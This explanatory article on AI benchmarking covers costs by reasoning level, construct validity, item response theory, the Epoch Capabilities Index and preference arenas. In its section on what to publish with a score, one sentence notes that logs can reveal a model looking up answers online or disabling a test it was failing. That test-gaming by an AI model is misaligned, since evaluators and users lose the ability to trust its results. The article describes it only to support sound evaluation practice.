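In both setups, the maximum reasoning level cost the least, probably because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves. On a graph, scores in the standard setup would therefore rise with reasoning level but mostly fall with money spent. The setup also mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With no reasoning, the adapted setup scored higher and cost less than the standard setup with maximum reasoning.

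The ranking of rival models can also change along the curve. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 led an index of several benchmarks at its maximum setting but was tied with its rivals one level lower. On most of the graphs OpenAI published, its models and Anthropic's had similar best scores, but OpenAI's models reached any given score at a much lower price. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI, like any developer, had picked graphs that flattered its models.

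A buyer with a fixed budget can use a pair of curves to see which model scores highest for that amount, and a buyer who needs 90% of answers to be right can see which model reaches that level at the lowest cost. For safety decisions, the right-hand end of the curves matters most. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the test has shown only that the model can do at least that well.

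### Training for the test

Models also differ in how much they were trained for the kind of problem a test contains. A developer can keep every test item out of its training data and still train a model on thousands of similar problems in the same format. Unlike contamination, this breaks no rule, and it may make the model more useful. But it can also give the model a higher score than another model that is equally good at everything else.

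The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied how benchmarks could drive so much progress despite such flaws. Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. Part of Hardt's answer is that a benchmark can rank models reliably even when their scores are unreliable. The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. The old scores were therefore still useful for choosing a model, even though they were wrong as a measure of how well computers recognise objects.

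Language models are harder to test under equal conditions because each learns from different data, whereas ImageNet's competitors all learned from the same set of training photographs. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt found that newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. When they gave every model the same extra training on problems of the relevant kind, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared, because much of it had come from better preparation for that kind of test.

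One possible remedy is to train every model on the task before testing it. Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). Before the extra training, the models' rankings often conflicted between benchmarks. Afterwards they agreed much better, so a model's rank on one benchmark became a fair guide to its rank on others.

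The method measures how good a model can become with preparation, which may differ from how good it is when a customer buys it. It also requires permission to train the model, which outsiders seldom have for the leading commercial systems. The method is harder to apply to long agent tasks, because few examples exist to train on. Extra training also does not erase answers that a model has already memorised.

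Hardt's argument is strongest when every model is tested under the same conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra under one setup but not under another, so even the order of the top two should be reported with the setup ARC Prize used.

### What to publish with a score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to record the exact version of the model, who hosted it, the instructions, the reasoning level and other settings, the version of the test code, and whether safeguards were on. They should also keep full logs of what the model received and produced. From the logs, testers can learn that a model looked up the answers online or disabled a test that its program was failing, which they could not tell from the final score.

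The guidance builds on AI 800-2, NIST's draft on running and reporting tests, and takes three aims from it: making results comparable, keeping the test close to real use and controlling costs. These aims can conflict. For example, ARC Prize's standard setup makes models easier to compare by withholding features that customers would have.

Testers should also use separate items for adjusting the setup and for the final score. Someone who rewrites the instructions until the score on 500 questions stops rising has partly fitted the instructions to those questions. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final test. If the company kept 125 of its 500 questions for the final test, though, the standard error of each score would double. A tester with a very large benchmark can set aside a smaller share for adjustments.

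SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-3 are both tests of agents. The document formally leaves such tests to other guidance, although it says that many of its practices apply to them.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for describing a test. Its 27 questions, some compulsory and some optional, cover who made the test and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable and valid it is. Readers of a completed form for SWE-bench Verified would have been warned that the benchmark's tasks came from public code. But two companies could cite the same form and still give their models different tools, so readers also need a record of each run.

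Even complete records do not always make two scores comparable. One company disclosed that it used 489 tasks, and another that it used 477. If both also published their results for each task, readcould recalculate the scores on the tasks both companies used. But if a model was tested without reasoning, readers could not work out how it would have scored with reasoning turned on unless someone ran it again.

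## Does a test measure the ability it is named after?

Suppose the company has tested models A and B on a reasoning benchmark, with many items and the same setup for both, and A scored 80% and B scored 90%. The company would like to conclude that B reasons better, and to rely on that conclusion when a customer asks whether B can find contradictions in a contract, even though the benchmark contained no contracts. The score is a guide to that task only if the benchmark measures reasoning rather than something merely correlated with it. In a primary school, for example, shoe size is correlated with arithmetic skill because older children tend to have bigger feet and know more arithmetic.

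A good ranking may be enough for choosing a product, and Hardt's work suggests that benchmarks can provide one even when their scores are unreliable. Whether a test measures the ability it is named after matters when someone uses the results to draw conclusions about tasks the test left out.

No single experiment can establish construct validity, so researchers combine several kinds of evidence. A reasoning test needs at least four. Its problems should require reasoning and little else (content validity). Models that do well on it should also do well on other reasoning tests (convergent validity), but it should rank models differently from, for example, a test of factual knowledge (discriminant validity). Its scores should also predict something outside the test, such as how often a model finds contradictions in real contracts (predictive validity).

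### From an idea to a score

Before anyone can collect such evidence, "reasoning" has to become something a tester can count. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that AI evaluation is a problem of social science measurement, adapt a framework that separates four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that ties the word to things an observer could see. The instrument consists of the questions, scoring rules and graders, and the measurements are the scores that come out. A reasoning test might go wrong at any of the four:

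| Level | In a reasoning test | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Anything from solving logic puzzles to weighing evidence | Developer and reader have different meanings in mind |
| Systematized concept | "Reaching conclusions by steps that each follow from the premises" | The definition leaves out weighing uncertain evidence |
| Instrument | 500 word problems and a program that checks final answers | The definition is about steps, but the program ignores them |
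| Measurements | 80% for A and 90% for B | The 500 problems are unlike the ones the reader cares about |

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. Mathematical reasoning is one of their examples. The description of the MATH benchmark refers to problem-solving ability, while that of FrontierMath refers to what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Some benchmarks count correct answers, and others examine the steps used to reach them. Without an explicit definition of mathematical reasoning, it is hard to know which meaning a score reflects. Some scores also correlate with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data, which suggests that they reflect something other than mathematical reasoning.

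Separating the levels shows which part of a test needs fixing. Suppose a team counts demeaning statements about social groups in a model's output by looking for certain patterns, such as comparing a group to animals. If the list of patterns omits slurs, the team needs to fix the definition, and hiring more careful graders will not help. If a bug leaves one pattern out of the total, the team needs to fix the instrument. Separating the levels also lets people who can't read the code debate the definition. In one of Wallach and colleagues' projects, the list had missed descriptions of disabled people as "inspirational".

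### What the questions contain

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a widely agreed definition. About 12% took all their items from whatever data was easily available, and another 27% took some of them that way. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

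These figures are approximate because many of the judgements were hard to make. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance was about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Building a test from whatever data is available can unintentionally distort what it measures. AIME, an American mathematics competition that many AI developers use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

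Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability, measure nothing else, choose representative items, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, study their errors, and argue openly for the test's validity. They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose developers said it was useful for probing "informal reasoning". GSM8K follows several of the recommendations, since its developers wrote new problems, gave the writers varied starting points and reported results over several runs.

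Besides reasoning, GSM8K's problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A model that fails one may have misread the story, made an arithmetic error or reasoned badly, and the score does not distinguish these. GSM8K's developers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark, so later testers could differ in whether they provided one. When other researchers wrote similar new problems, models scored markedly lower on them, probably because the original problems were in the models' training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of the ability to solve school mathematics problems, but that difficulties arise when people treat its scores as evidence about logical reasoning in general.

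### Do reasoning tests agree with each other and differ from the rest?

The second and third kinds of evidence require many models' scores on many tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded four benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar and four because answer formatting distorted the results. They grouped the other 48 by the ability or tendency each was meant to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

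The reasoning tests largely agreed with one another, as tests of the same ability should, but they agreed about as well with tests of knowledge. To check this on individual questions, Desai and colleagues took pairs of benchmarks, hid a fifth of the models' results and predicted them in two ways. One method used a single ability estimate per model for both benchmarks, and the other used a separate estimate for each. They judged the predictions by AUC, the chance that a method assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

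In these data, reasoning tests differed from knowledge tests no more than they differed from each other. Allowing separate abilities for the two tests in a pair raised AUC by 0.011 when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge, by 0.016 when both tested reasoning, and by 0.002 when both tested knowledge. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct, the mixed pairs should have shown the largest gain.

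The same method can find a real distinction between abilities. Some benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and others penalise it for refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second, and modelling the two as separate abilities raised AUC by 0.062.

Some tests seem to have the wrong name. In a typical question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. If the company's model B beat A on BBQ, B might be less biased or might just be better at recognizing when a question has no answer.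 According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report with a new commercial model.

A test's format can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free answers. Among the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Two reasoning tests may therefore agree partly because both are multiple-choice. Agreement between tests of the same ability in different formats would be stronger evidence that they measure that ability.

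Safety tests with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all. They may still be good tests. "Safe" behaviour may combine traits that need not occur together, like the five signs doctors add up in the Apgar score to assess newborn babies. If so, a company can't treat one refusal test as a substitute for another.

The overlap between reasoning and knowledge could also come from differences in model size. The open models Desai and colleagues studied ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Similarly, across a whole primary school, children who spell well tend to be good at arithmetic because both skills improve with age, even though they are different skills. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis does not remove the general effect of size.

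### Separating abilities from size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by one of the authors of the 445-benchmark review, tries to remove it. Psychologists often analyse test results with a latent factor model, which explains many scores by a few hidden abilities:

score on a test = (weight of each ability in that test × the system's level of that ability, added up) + error specific to that test

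A computer estimates the weights and the levels from the scores alone. If two tests measure the same hidden ability, both should have large weights on it, and an unrelated test should have a small one. The weights therefore provide a numerical check on both convergent and discriminant validity.

Kearns made two changes and called the result the structured capabilities model. First, each ability depends partly on the logarithm of the AI model's number of parameters. Second, scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing, because a multiple-choice score can't fall much below that level or exceed 100%.

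Kearns took the results of 4,395 open models on BIG-Bench Hard from a public leaderboard, which gives a single overall score for this varied set of puzzles. He used 19 of its 23 tasks, because the leaderboard did not report the other four for every model. In the ordinary latent factor model, one ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and it rose with model size. Kearns argues that this supposed general ability was mostly a stand-in for size. In the structured model, three abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first mattered most in counting and simple parsing, the second in tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third in keeping track of objects or events over several steps. On this evidence, a single "reasoning" score for BIG-Bench Hard would mix at least three abilities.

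But the S-shaped curve alone, not the addition of model size, seems to have split the general ability. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and its three main abilities accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. Adding size made the overall fit slightly worse, although it improved two indices that weigh fit against complexity.

Kearns then tested how well the structured model predicts scores. For each of the 19 tasks, he estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to the remaining task, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. It beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in error was not statistically significant,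 and one task accounted for about 70% of it.

Kearns considers the three abilities valid only to the extent that a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, can show. All 19 tasks were multiple-choice, so the analysis cannot rule out the format effect that Desai and colleagues found.

### Can scores alone measure a capability?

Voudouris and colleagues think approaches like this are wrong to start from systems' scores. As their tea-cup example suggested, an average score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. They call a capability a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, because it concerns what a system would do in cases nobody has tried. To measure it, a tester has to establish how hard each task is without looking at the system's results.

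Their main target among statistical methods is item response theory, which estimates systems' abilities and items' difficulties together. In its simplest form, a system of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time, and when ability is one unit higher, 73% of the time. In most AI research, the formula summarises results rather than describing a capability, because ability and difficulty are both estimated from the same table of right and wrong answers. An item is "hard" only in the sense that many systems failed it. A long multiplication and a subtle riddle could have the same difficulty for entirely different reasons, so nobody could use that number to write another equally hard item or to predict what would happen on a task too dangerous to set.

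The estimates can also shift when researchers add other systems to the analysis, although one system's capability cannot depend on which others took the test. Kearns describes two earlier analyses that give some evidence of this. One, of 29 models, found three separate abilities, and the other, of 591 models, found a general ability and one other. The analyses also used different tests, so the change of models may not be the only cause.

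The objection does not apply to every use of item response theory. Psychologists who study human memory can predict from theory which lists people will find hard to recall, and they use the statistical model to make the measurement more precise. The objection does apply to Kearns's three abilities, which were given their meaning only after the computer had grouped the tasks. It also applies to counts of how often testers provoke an AI model into bad behaviour, because the counts depend on which provocations the testers thought of.

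If an ability estimated from test scores reliably predicts which model will serve customers better, a company can use the estimate to choose a product, even without knowing why the prediction works.

### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) offer a way to measure difficulty first. José Hernández-Orallo worked on both this method and the paper on dispositions that cites it with approval.

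The method begins by rating every question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

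OpenAI's GPT-4o model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written descriptions and examples for each level. On a sample of questions, its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Next, the researchers give the questions to a system. For each scale, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that failures are likely to come from the demand that scale measures. They plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The system's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

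Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and scored an average of 62% on the questions used. If someone repeated the level-5 questions until they made up most of the test, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. Adding other systems would not change the ability either, because the calculation uses only one system's answers. Measuring ability this way therefore avoids two of the objections to ordinary scores.

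The ratings also provide evidence about what a test's questions require. A set of civil service exam questions used to test logical reasoning made considerable demands on most of the other abilities too, so a low score could have many causes. By contrast, the questions in three tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of demands that they could hardly separate a good system from a very good one.

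Zhou and colleagues also found signs that reasoning and knowledge can vary separately. Among their 15 models, knowledge depended mainly on size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved in models trained to work through a problem before answering, including some small ones that knew relatively little. Desai and colleagues may have failed to separate the two because both improved together in most of their models. A developer who wants to show that a reasoning test measures more than knowledge could therefore test models that are strong in one and weak in the other.

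### Predicting success

Comparing the two profiles gives a rough prediction. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. To predict more accurately, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each system, using the system's past results to learn which combinations of demands led to success.

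The predictors had an average AUC of 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks. This fell to 0.81 when whole tasks were left out of the training, and to 0.75 when whole benchmarks were left out. An AUC of 0.75 means that if a system got one question from an unfamiliar benchmark right and another wrong, the predictor would give the first a higher probability of success about three times in four. Predicting from a system's average score does no better than chance, because it gives every question the same probability. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did as well as the ratings-based predictors on familiar tasks, but it needed far more computation and did much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks.

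This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about difficulty, but weaker evidence for 18 separate abilities, because predictors that used only six of the ratings did about as well. The full version also used figures for guessing, length and unusualness, which describe the question more than the skill it needs. The drop on unfamiliar benchmarks was larger for the reasoning models, which now lead the field. The best of them solved a fair share of level-5 questions, so the set needs harder items before it can measure stronger systems well.

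A later paper, *Scales++* (2025), rates questions on 16 of the scales, again using GPT-4o, and uses the ratings to choose small sets of questions that can replace a full benchmark. This makes testing cheaper, but it doesn't check whether the abilities predict how a system performs at work.

The predictions by Kearns and by Zhou and colleagues were all about other test questions. Only 31% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with a more realistic setting. The company could make such a comparison itself by giving a few hundred contracts with known contradictions to a dozen or more models and checking whether their reasoning scores predict how many contradictions they find. It should then check whether knowledge scores or the models' sizes predict the results equally well. If they do, the company has a usable way to choose a model for contracts, but no evidence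 that the benchmark measures reasoning.

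## Can results from many tests be combined into one capability scale?

Models released years apart are hard to compare because few tests suit them all. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, released in 2023, solved 92% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K but only 1% of the competition problems in OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5, released in 2025, solved about 90% of the competition problems. On GSM8K, GPT-5 could beat GPT-4 by at most eight points, which is too few to show how far it has moved ahead. The competition problems cannot separate GPT-4 from much weaker models, which also score close to zero.

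A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. This often happens within a year or two. Testers then move on to harder benchmarks, so old and new models have few tests in common. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gathered only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

### Linking tests through shared systems

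If two systems have no test in common, a third system that took both of their tests can link them. Ho and colleagues do this with the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped curve used in item response theory. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope is how sharply scores rise with capability around that point. The slope is steep when the questions are similar in difficulty and shallow when they range from easy to very hard.

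Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. An old system scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 0. A middle system scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It also scores 27% on the hard test, which puts that test's difficulty one unit above the system's capability, at 3. A new system takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. That is three units above the old system's capability, although the two systems never took the same test.

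With real data, nobody knows the difficulties or slopes in advance. A computer starts from a guess, predicts every score, and adjusts all the values together until the squared differences between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible. A small penalty discourages extreme values. Many solutions fit equally well, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. The scale's zero and unit are therefore set by convention, as they are in Celsius.

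Item response theory usually applies to single questions. Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark as one large question, because testers often publish only the average score. This let them use far more data, but it makes the result depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

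Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius set the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. The index drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026 and covered about 230 models by September, when Epoch AI's estimates included these:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
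|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed by convention |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by convention |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The last three models are within 1.5 points of each other, and each has an interval about six points wide. Part of that uncertainty is about how far the scale stretches beyond GPT-5, which affects all three alike, so their order may be more certain than it appears from the intervals. But a buyer has little reason to prefer one of the three based on these figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later took the lead with 166, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top.

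The estimates are much less precise for models far from the two fixed points. For example, a version of StableLM, a weak model from 2023, has an ECI of 54 with an interval from 33 to 72.

A model's score can change even if nobody tests it again, because Epoch AI re-estimates all scores when new results arrive. Epoch AI previously estimated Fable 5's score at 161.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.2. It has also changed its fitting method. It now calculates a range of plausible values for each model and reports their mean, and it includes a model only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. Index values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same edition.

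The single number predicts scores fairly well. In the original data, it accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on the average benchmark with more than 40 results. But some of the links between benchmarks are weak. In a set of results that Epoch AI published, only five models had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. At these extremes the curves are nearly flat, so a small change in score implies a large change in capability. The two benchmarks therefore have to be linked mostly through others of intermediate difficulty.

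### The curve decides the sizes

Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, for example, an increase of about five points corresponded to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

In the equation, gaining a given number of points always multiplies the odds of success on a particular benchmark by the same amount. If five points double the odds, they raise a score of 50% to 67%, or a score of 90% to about 95%. These two gains count as equal because Ho and colleagues chose that S-shaped curve for its simplicity. Other curves also rise smoothly from 0% to 100%.

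Suppose three systems score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Their capabilities on the usual curve are about −1, 0 and +2, so the second gap is twice the first. Other curves give the same order but different gaps:

| Curve | Shape | Second gap ÷ first gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in the ECI | Symmetrical S | 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log, 1 − e^(−e^x) | Slow start, quick finish | 1.4 |
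| Log-log, e^(−e^(−x)) | Quick start, slow finish | 2.7 |
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | No bends in between | 1.7 |

Using many benchmarks narrows the choice of curve, because the same shape has to fit all of them, with only its position and slope changing. But different shapes can still fit about equally well. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with the cut-off straight line, the line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the curve. It is also an assumption that every benchmark follows the same shape. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would determine little more than the models' order.

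IQ has the same problem. Test designers fit scores to a bell curve by convention, so the step from 85 to 100 is defined as equal to the step from 130 to 145. Nobody has shown that the two steps represent equal differences in intelligence.

The choice of curve matters less for broad comparisons. GPT-4 is below GPT-5, which is below Fable 5, so the gap from GPT-4 to Fable 5 must be larger than the gap from GPT-5 to Fable 5 on any scale that keeps this order. Stretching or squeezing the scale also doesn't change how many months one model is behind another. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3. The first model above that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. The uncertainty in both scores could change that figure by months.

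### Ratings from head-to-head votes

Preference arenas put models on a common scale without any answer key. In the best known, LMArena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings. In the Bradley–Terry model, each system has a strength s, and

probability that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same idea on another scale. If R is the rating, then s = 10^(R/400), and the formula becomes

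probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

This is the same S-shaped curve as before, with an opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 120 points means about 2 to 1. On AA-3D, a test in which people judge interactive 3D scenes, GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1271, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If those ratings follow the usual Elo formula, Astra would win about 57% of direct comparisons.

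Bradley–Terry strengths form a ratio scale. Doubling a system's strength doubles its odds against every opponent, and a system with zero strength always loses. But the scale measures success in votes, not how much better one system is than another. Suppose two bakeries sell nearly identical loaves, one slightly fresher. If 95% of customers choose the fresher loaf, its strength is 19 times the other's, but it is not 19 times as good. A single set of ratings also cannot describe voters who prefer system A to B, B to C and C to A, as they might if each system were best at a different kind of request.

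Arena ratings also depend on which models developers enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that LMArena had let a few large developers test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also found that large commercial developers received far more of the voting data than the makers of open models, which could help them train for the kinds of requests arena users make. LMArena's operators disputed the analysis, saying that any developer could submit more versions, so LMArena had not been unfair to those who submitted fewer.

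Choosing the best of many results biases the rating upward, even if everyone is allowed to do it. If 27 equally good versions each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Rating the chosen version again with new votes would remove this bias, but if the versions differed, the company would still benefit from having picked the one that voters liked most. That version may suit the arena's visitors better without being any better for the company's customers.

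### Benchmarks follow the models

People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so new tests get harder as models improve. Combining these tests is like tracking a child's height with a new ruler every year, matching each ruler to the last few centimetres of the previous one. If the centimetres shrink with each new ruler, the child will seem to grow faster. Education researchers face this problem when they link tests for successive school years. Older pupils' progress can seem to speed up or slow down depending on the method used.

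To check how much their results depended on particular benchmarks, Ho and colleagues re-estimated the rate of progress 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64 of the paper's original units a year. They also compared benchmarks for which leading developers had published scores with those the developers had ignored. Models seemed only 0.12 units more capable on the first group, a difference that equals about two and a half months of progress and could easily be chance. This is some evidence against widespread training for particular tests. But leaving out benchmarks at random cannot reveal a bias that most of them share, such as a gradual shift towards the skills that developers are working on.

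### More than one kind of ability

The case for a single scale is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories. Some of this correlation probably comes from comparing small, old models with large, new ones, so it may be weaker among the similar models a buyer has to choose between.

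Epoch AI's own figures for such rivals show this. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared it with Claude Fable 5.1:

| Model | General ECI | Software engineering ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. Epoch AI calculates these narrower scores by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A mathematics score of 170 therefore means Astra does as well on mathematics tests as a model with a general ECI of 170 would. For a software company, the last column is more relevant than Astra's two-point lead in the general index.

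Differences like this can follow a pattern. Greg Burnham, whose analysis Ho and colleagues cite, used nearly the same data and found that two numbers per model explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to general capability. He called the second "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models tended to be strong in programming and weaker in vision and mathematics.

The order of the top models can therefore depend on which tests an index includes and how it weights them. On a rival index run by Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 ranks first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Astra leads on some of the index's tests, including one of scientific research on a computer and one of robotics, while Fable leads on physics reasoning and factual knowledge.

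The mix of tests matters even more for decisions about danger. The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to produce a separate cybersecurity index, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. If the company's new model gained five points on the general index, the company would still know very little about whether the model was better at breaking into computers.

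A high index score also doesn't show that a model is good enough for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Judging whether AI progress is accelerating requires comparing the sizes of gains on the scale, so doubts about the scale affect the answer. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the capabilities of models that set a record on release. The fit was best when the lines met in April 2024. The record rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards, nearly twice as fast. However, the same method also found acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulated data that had none, so this result was weak evidence.

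Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a stronger case. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and compared how well they predicted the later part. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, the length of software task that models can complete, and an index of mathematics tests. The best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated the rise in the ECI record at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the earlier kind.

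These rates come from different parts of the scale. Every record-setting model released before September 2024 scored 130 or less, and every record-setting reasoning model scored above 136. It is therefore hard to tell whether capabilities improved faster after that date or whether each point above about 136 represents a smaller improvement than a point lower on the scale. If each higher point represented 43% as much improvement as a lower one, the two rates of improvement would be equal.

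This could plausibly have happened because many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and they concentrated on mathematics, programming and problems with several steps, which are the strengths of reasoning models. If a decathlon replaced several running events with throwing events, the best throwers would rise in the overall ranking even if nobody had become a better athlete. In the ECI data, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. A shift towards tests that suit the newest models could explain this, because such tests separate those models sharply from the rest. But the slopes might also be steeper because the questions within each new benchmark are more alike in difficulty.

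The three measures that show an acceleration are not independent evidence against this explanation. The mathematics index uses benchmarks that are also in the ECI, and the third measure consists mostly of software tasks. Epoch AI warns that all three lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have trained their models hardest. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but this is weak evidence that progress elsewhere stayed steady. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, and it includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

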